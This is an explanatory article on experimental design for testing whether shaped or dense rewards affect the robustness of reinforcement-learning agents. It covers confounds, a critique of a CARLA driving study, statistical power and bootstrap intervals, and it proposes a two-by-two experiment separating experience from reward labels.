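The scale of the reward can also affect the result. If two routes are worth 1 and 0.9 and $\alpha$, the weight on randomness, is 0.1, an agent trained with maximum-entropy learning takes the second route 27% of the time. Multiplying all rewards by ten without changing $\alpha$ reduces this to about once in 22,000 episodes. Eysenbach and Levine found that this kind of randomness helps when something blocks the usual route, so a difference in reward scale could be mistaken for an effect of reward density.

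Unequal tuning can reverse a ranking. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for agents that must respect safety limits, three algorithms earned rewards of between 25 and 34 on a pushing task when the setting that limits how far PPO can move its policy in one update was 0.3. Lowering the setting to 0.1 raised their rewards to about 81, which put them ahead of a rival that had been beating them.

Researchers can also select favourable runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) warns against reporting only the best few. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best three of ten runs will average about 11 points above the true mean. Picking the highest score within each run has a similar effect. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues found that one Atari algorithm had appeared better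 than another because its inventors reported maximum scores. The rival scored far higher when Agarwal and colleagues measured it the same way.

Finally, something else may have changed along with the reward, such as the opponent in the drone races.

### A driving study with several of these problems

In *Driving Beyond Privilege* (December 2025), Feeza Khan Khanzada and Jaerock Kwon compared sparse and dense rewards on familiar and new routes. Their agents drove in the CARLA simulator, using overhead images. Each agent learned a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, and practised using its predictions.

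In the lane-following task, the dense reward penalised collisions, lane crossings and straying from the centre, and rewarded progress and a speed of about 20 km/h. The sparse reward gave 1 for arriving without a collision and 0 otherwise. One group of sparse-reward agents also used hindsight relabelling. Another used distillation, which trained each agent's world model to match that of an already trained dense-reward agent. The distilled agents still learned their policies from the sparse reward alone.

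The table shows averages over three seeds.

| Training | Success, familiar routes | Success, new routes | Retention | Collisions per km, familiar | Collisions per km, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 69.5% | 40.3% | 0.58 | 2.6 | 10.0 |
| Sparse | 0% | 1.2% | – | 25.0 | 22.9 |
| Sparse with hindsight | 66.3% | 45.5% | 0.69 | 0.5 | 16.9 |
| Sparse with distilled world model | 92.5% | 49.5% | 0.54 | 0.4 | 9.7 |

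The distilled agents had the best success rate on new routes but the lowest retention. They led the dense-reward agents by 23 points on familiar routes but only 9 on new ones, so better learning could account for their entire lead on the new routes. They would still be the best choice for driving those new routes.

The dense-reward and hindsight agents had closer success rates on familiar routes, about 3 points apart. On new routes, the hindsight agents did 5 points better, and their success rate fell less. This is some evidence that sparse rewards make agents more robust, but the hindsight agents also learned from failure differently, through relabelling. Testing a dense-reward group with relabelling would show how much that contributed.

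The hindsight agents failed less often than the dense-reward agents on new routes but collided more often. A collision ends the episode, so either more of their failures were crashes, or they crashed after a shorter distance. They also crossed lane markings 168 times per kilometre, compared with 69 for the dense-reward agents. Whether they performed better on the new routes depends on whether an unfinished trip is as bad as a crash.

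All of this is uncertain because there were only three seeds. The 95% confidence interval for the 5-point difference on new routes runs from about 0 to 11 points. For the 3-point difference on familiar routes, it runs from about −9 to 16, so the two groups may not be well matched. One seed can also dominate an average. The dense-reward agents averaged 2.6 collisions per kilometre on familiar routes, with a reported spread of 3.7, which is consistent with two seeds having no collisions and the third having about 7.8 per kilometre.

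The plain sparse-reward agents never learned to drive, so their results don't measure robustness. Their retention is undefined, and they had slightly fewer collisions on new routes than on familiar ones.

Other details complicate the comparison. Khanzada and Kwon multiplied the dense reward by 100, although their algorithm compresses large values, which may have limited the effect. The distilled agents benefited from the dense-reward agent's training as well as their own. The new routes may also have been harder, since some had several turns, while the training routes were short sections of a longer route. Training some agents on the test routes would show how much of the drop in performance came from difficulty and how much from unfamiliarity.

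In a second task, the agents had to overtake a slower car and return to their lane.

| Training | Success, familiar | Success, new | Overtakes, familiar | Overtakes, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 95.3% | 0.2% | 71.2% | 0.7% |
| Sparse | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sparse with hindsight | 1.1% | 0.3% | 13.3% | 0.2% |
| Sparse with distilled world model | 93.2% | 6.2% | 93.3% | 11.0% |

Here the dense-reward and distilled agents had similar success rates on familiar routes, but the distilled agents succeeded 27 times as often on new ones. This is the study's best evidence that training a policy on a dense reward can make it depend on familiar conditions. However, the distilled agents still failed on 94% of new routes. The two groups' rates of completed overtakes also differed on familiar routes, at 71% for the dense-reward agents and 93% for the distilled ones, so they were similar there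 only by success rate. Success was supposed to require a completed overtake, so it is unclear how the dense-reward agents could succeed more often than they overtook.

The hindsight agents have the highest retention on this task, 0.32, because they went from almost no successes to even fewer.

Khanzada and Kwon also combined hindsight with distillation. On the lane-following task, either technique alone raised success on familiar routes from 0% to at least 66%, but agents trained with both never succeeded. Techniques should therefore be tested together as well as separately, since one that helps alone can hurt in combination.

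### Putting the agents on an equal footing

The first control is to score all agents on the same measure of task success. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book on training language models, describes a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. *Intention-Conditioned Flow Occupancy Models* (2025) reports training agents on a dense distance reward but measuring them on the original sparse task. Using the same measure rules out differences that come only from how each reward assigns points.

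The next control is to compare agents both after equal numbers of training steps and at equal training scores. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning*, the sparse-reward agents caught up only late in training, so a robustness test halfway through would have favoured the dense-reward agents simply because they had learned more of the task.

The same study includes a test that would suit this comparison. An agent trained on simple cubic crystals had to align face-centred cubic ones, which produce different X-ray patterns. It turned about 78% of them to the wrong axis, while agents trained on several cubic types aligned them all correctly. The researchers did not report this test for agents trained with the sparse reward. Running it on fully trained agents from both reward types would compare their robustness without a gap in training success affecting the result.

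To match agents on training score, an experimenter can save copies of each policy during training and choose copies that succeed, say, 90% of the time. The first copy to score 90% tends to be one that got a lucky measurement, so the experimenter should average scores over neighbouring copies and then test the chosen copy again on new episodes. Scores can vary a lot between copies. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026), the scores of typical DQN runs had a standard deviation of 5 to 21 points over the last 20 saved copies.

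Comparing agents at equal scores rules out the simplest training explanation, that the more robust agent just learned the task better, but it makes the agents differ in other ways. A sparse-reward agent that takes five times as many steps to reach 90% has also encountered much more of its environment. An experiment should therefore report comparisons at both equal steps and equal scores, because they test different things.

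Reward scale is hard to equalise. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025) describes sparse versions of simulated robot tasks that give the same total reward as the dense originals. But 30 points given at once is a larger single reward than 1 point in each of 30 steps, and matching the largest reward instead would make the totals differ. A practical solution is to try each reward at several scales and check whether the ranking changes.

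Each reward should also get the same number of tuning trials, over the same range of settings. The experimenter should choose the settings by training score, without looking at the robustness test, and then retrain with new seeds, since the best of many trials was probably lucky.

Any technique used with one reward should also be used with the other. In *FIERCE* (Tan, Tu and colleagues, 2026), for example, robots receive a penalty when a learned model predicts failure. In the control condition, the model still learns to predict failures, but the penalty has a weight of zero, so a difference between the conditions can't come from training the extra model.

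### Separating experience from reward

Even well-matched agents usually learn from different experience, because each reward leads its agent to different places. An experimenter can remove this difference by recording one set of experience and labelling every step in one copy with the shaped reward and in another with the sparse reward. Agents then learn from these recordings without acting, which is called offline reinforcement learning. If the agents trained on the two copies differ in robustness, wider exploration can't be the reason.

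This control can mislead. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the rewards in recorded data with zeros, random numbers or the true rewards with their signs reversed. Agents trained on this data often still performed well. On a task where a one-legged robot hops forward, some even outperformed agents trained on the true reward.

An offline agent can learn to reach a goal without useful rewards because of the algorithm's caution and the way people collect data. Offline algorithms assign low values to actions whose results the data don't show, so their agents tend to stay in recorded situations. Suppose the recordings come from a grid with a key and some lava, and each recording stops when the agent touches lava. The longest recordings are then those in which the agent reached the key and stayed there. An agent that tends to stay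 in recorded situations will therefore go to the key, even if all its rewards are zero.

An experiment that relabels recorded data with different rewards needs a group of agents trained with zero reward. If that group does as well as the others, the recorded data determined the behaviour and the experiment has not compared the rewards. Li, Misra and colleagues similarly recommend training on wrong rewards as a standard check.

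In another test, both groups train on their own reward for most of the run and then on the success-only reward for, say, the last fifth. This gives an agent that loops around a checkpoint a reason to stop, but an agent on the pit-side route would still have no reason to leave it. A difference between the groups that remains after this final phase is therefore more likely to come from what the agents discovered earlier than from a bonus that still distorts their goal. If the phase is too short, old habits may remain, and if it is very long, it may erase the effect under study. Testing the agents at several points during the phase would show which is happening.

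### Is it the frequency of the reward?

One way to test whether frequent rewards matter in themselves is to use Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping and starting estimates. The test compares two groups of agents that store their estimates in a table. One group receives shaping rewards, while the other starts with its estimates set to the potentials and receives a reward only at the goal.

A similar comparison is possible with a neural network. Let the network produce $f(s,a)$, and define the agent's estimate as $Q(s,a) = \Phi(s) + f(s,a)$, where the potential $\Phi$ stays fixed. With only the task's reward $r$, the error that Q-learning corrects is

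$$r + \gamma \max_{a'}\left[\Phi(s') + f(s',a')\right] - \Phi(s) - f(s,a)$$

Since $\Phi(s')$ is the same for every action, this equals

$$r + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'} f(s',a') - f(s,a)$$

which is the error for an ordinary network $f$ that receives the shaping reward. With the same starting weights and the same experience, both networks therefore change identically, unless the algorithm does something extra, such as capping large rewards.

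If agents with either version are more robust than unshaped ones, the information in the potential is the cause. Frequent rewards can't be, because the agents with the built-in potential don't receive them. If the two versions give different results, the experimenter should suspect a programming error or too few seeds.

Another group could start with the average potential added to every estimate. This constant gives no guidance about where to go, but Müller and Kudenko found that the general level of the starting estimates can determine whether an agent learns at all.

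### Raising the difficulty gradually

A single test condition can favour either agent. In the invented results below, two robots train on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.6 and are then tested on more slippery floors.

| Friction | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (training) | 95% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 92% |
| 0.4 | 90% | 86% |
| 0.3 | 84% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 74% |

A test at 0.3 would favour robot A by 4 points, and a test at 0.2 would favour robot B by 34. Graded tests also help separate robustness from a difference in training. If one robot were 10 points ahead at 0.6 and at every other level, it would probably just be better at the task. A gap that starts near zero and grows with the disturbance is much better evidence of robustness. This works less well if both robots succeed every time in training, because equal scores of 100% can hide a difference in how close they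 came to failing.

The experimenter can also search for the conditions that hurt each agent most, as *Adversarial Policies* did by training opponents. Each agent needs its own search with the same budget, because an attack designed for one may not work on the other. Trying every attack on both agents then shows whether one agent is harder to defeat or its search went badly.

The worst result in a search for an agent's weaknesses tends to exaggerate the weakness. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time in every condition. If the experimenter tests 1,000 conditions for 20 episodes each, the worst one will very likely have a success rate of 65% or less by chance. The experimenter should rerun that condition with many new episodes before reporting it.

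### How many seeds are enough?

The number of seeds depends on how much results vary and how small a difference the experimenter wants to detect. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation between seeds and $\delta$ the difference in question. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, called 80% power, each condition requires about

$$n \approx 2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

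seeds. If both $\sigma$ and $\delta$ are 10 points, this gives 2 × 7.84 = 15.7, or 16 seeds per condition. A t-test requires one more, because the experimenter has to estimate $\sigma$ from the data. Halving the difference to 5 points raises the number to 63. With only three seeds per condition, the difference would have to be about 30 points for an 80% chance of detection.

Comparisons based on five random seeds can easily mislead. In *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer compared two identical algorithms on a simulated running task using five seeds, and a standard test found a significant difference (p = 0.031). In another example, where the two versions did differ, they calculated a 51% chance of missing the difference with five seeds and a 19% chance with ten.

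A small pilot study can also make the main study too small. According to Colas and colleagues, an estimate of $\sigma$ from five runs can easily be 40% too low. In one of their calculations, that error reduced the number of seeds that seemed necessary from 17 to 7. They recommend at least 20 runs in the pilot and more seeds in the main study than the formula suggests.

Extra test episodes can't replace extra seeds. Tan and colleagues ran 200 final trials for some of their simulated robot policies but trained each condition only once, and they acknowledge that this does not measure variation between training runs. If a policy succeeds in 90% of 200 trials, its success rate is known to within about 4 points, but another seed could produce a policy that scores 20 points lower. Using too few test episodes can also make results unreliable. Verma also mentions a 36-question evaluation whose ranking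 changed when it grew to 500 questions.

Pairing runs by seed can reduce the number of seeds a test needs. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* reports 50 seeds shared by all its methods, which let the researchers compare runs with the same seed and average the differences. If paired scores have a correlation of 0.5, eight pairs estimate the difference between conditions as precisely as 16 unpaired seeds per condition. However, agents with different rewards soon act differently, and the same seed may then no longer give them similar luck. Testing all agents on the same levels is still useful, because it prevents one group from getting easier levels.

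### Bootstrap intervals and interquartile means

A bootstrap interval shows how much an average might change with other seeds, without assuming that scores follow a bell curve. Suppose 16 agents are trained on each reward. A program draws 16 scores at random from each group, allowing repeats, and records the difference between the two averages. It does this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. The program has to draw whole agents, because drawing individual episodes would treat 1,000 episodes from one agent as 1,000 separate training runs.

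The method fails when the sample is too small to show how results vary. If three agents happen to learn the safe route past the pit, they all score 100% on the wet floor. Every draw then averages 100%, so the interval has no width, although the next agent might take the pit-side route and score 73%. *CRAX* reports a milder case from real experiments, where the interval on two of its eight tasks was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the early runs happened to have similar results.

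Ten runs may not be enough either. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example in which several types of interval computed from ten runs of DQN missed the true average, and accurate bootstrap intervals needed about 20 runs. *Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarks, also warns that bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow. Colas and colleagues advise against using the bootstrap to test for a difference with fewer than 20 runs. They prefer Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to vary by different amounts.

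Agarwal and colleagues recommend summarising scores with the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the runs and averages the rest, so one extreme run has little effect. For benchmarks with several tasks, they draw the bootstrap samples separately within each task to keep every task in the comparison.

The interquartile mean is useful for measuring typical performance, but it can hide the failures that matter most for robustness. If 12 of 16 agents always succeed on the wet floor and four always fail, the interquartile mean is 100% because it discards the lowest quarter of scores, while the ordinary mean is 75%. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend plotting the share of runs that exceed each score, which would show the four failures. A robustness study should include that plot or the individual scores, along with a measure of performance in unlucky episodes,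 such as CVaR.

### When matching removes the effect

Matching agents on everything can remove the effect an experimenter is looking for. Suppose shaped and sparse-reward agents both succeed 95% of the time in training, but on a wet floor shaped agents succeed 85% of the time and sparse-reward agents 70%. The experimenter then trains both kinds on the same recordings, and both score 70% on the wet floor. Shaping still affects robustness, because in ordinary training it raised the wet-floor score by 15 points, apparently by leading agents to more useful experience.

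In this example, shaping causes robustness by widening coverage. If the shaped agents had wider coverage only because someone gave them a larger exploration bonus, coverage would be a confound. The measurements could look the same in both cases, so the experimenter has to know what caused the difference in coverage. Settings that people choose separately from the reward should be the same for the shaped and sparse-reward agents. At least one version of the experiment should let the consequences of the reward vary.

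Shaping can make agents perform better in new conditions, such as on wet floors, just because they have learned the task better by the end of training. A company that can train for only a million steps may reasonably prefer shaping for that reason. But to test whether shaping makes agents more robust than equally skilled agents trained on sparse rewards, a researcher has to compare agents with matching training scores.

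Matching agents on training performance can also make the groups less alike. Suppose all 20 shaped agents reach 90% in training but only eight of 20 sparse-reward agents do. Comparing the eight with the 20 leaves out the sparse-reward agents that had trouble exploring. The eight may have found an easy route early, and that route may be safe or dangerous. Reporting the results for all 40 agents alongside the matched comparison would reveal this selection.

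### A two-by-two experiment

The following experiment would show whether shaping affects robustness and, if so, whether it does so through the experience the agent gathers or through the reward it learns from. A reward normally both guides the agent's exploration and scores the steps it takes, and the experiment separates these two functions.

The task is a larger version of the room with the pit. A program generates many layouts, each with several routes to the goal, some of which run beside a pit. The floor is always dry in training. The sparse reward is 1 for reaching the goal. The shaped reward adds a potential based on the length of the shortest path, so both rewards have the same optimal policies.

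In the first stage, 32 agents train on each reward for the same number of steps, long enough for both groups to succeed about 95% of the time. The software records everything they do. In the second stage, two new agents learn from each agent's recordings. One learns from steps labelled with the sparse reward and the other from the same steps labelled with the shaped reward. The resulting four groups of 32 agents use the same algorithm, reward scale and number of updates. A third new agent learns from each set of recordings with every reward set to zero, to check whether the labels matter.

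The experimenter then freezes all the policies and tests them on the same new layouts, first with a dry floor and then with a wet one, where each step beside a pit carries a 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2 risk of falling. In further tests, the experimenter blocks each agent's preferred route and searches for layouts where the agent fails. The main result, chosen in advance, is the average success rate across the three wet-floor risk levels.

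If the standard deviation between agents is 10 points, 32 agents per group give 80% power to detect an interaction in which the effect of the labels differs by 10 points between the two kinds of recordings. Detecting a 10-point effect of either factor alone takes 8 to 16 agents per group, depending on how similar the agents that share recordings are.

The table shows possible success rates on the wet floors if all four groups succeed about 95% of the time in training.

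| Sparse recordings, sparse labels | Sparse recordings, shaped labels | Shaped recordings, sparse labels | Shaped recordings, shaped labels | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 85% | 85% | Shaping helps by leading agents to better experience |
| 70% | 85% | 70% | 85% | Shaping helps agents learn more from the same experience |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 85% | Shaping helps only when it does both jobs |
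| 85% | 85% | 70% | 70% | Shaping narrows or misdirects experience |
| 85% | 70% | 85% | 70% | Shaped labels teach a more fragile policy |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | Any effect is too small to detect |

An ordinary comparison of sparse and shaped rewards includes only the groups in the first and fourth columns. The first three patterns all have 70% and 85% in those columns, so the comparison could not distinguish them.

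The patterns lead to different advice. If shaping helps by changing the experience the agent collects, a designer could collect data with the shaped reward and then train the final policy on the sparse one, much as Khanzada and Kwon used a dense reward to train only the world model. If it helps through the reward labels on that experience, the final policy needs the shaped reward too. If shaping narrows the agent's experience, the designer could keep it and add exploration or more varied starting points.

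Some results would call for another experiment. If the groups with sparse recordings succeed only 70% of the time in training, their lower scores on wet floors may reflect poor learning, and the first stage should run longer. If the agents with zero reward do as well as the others, the recordings and the algorithm's caution determine the behaviour, so the comparison of labels is uninformative. If the original 64 agents differ in robustness but the four groups that learned from their recordings do not, the effect may depend on agents acting on their own policies while they learn, which those four groups never do.

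Repeating the experiment with a distance reward that isn't potential-based would test the effect of changing the goal. If shaped labels lower robustness with the distance reward but not with the potential-based one, the likely cause is that the distance reward favours a different policy.
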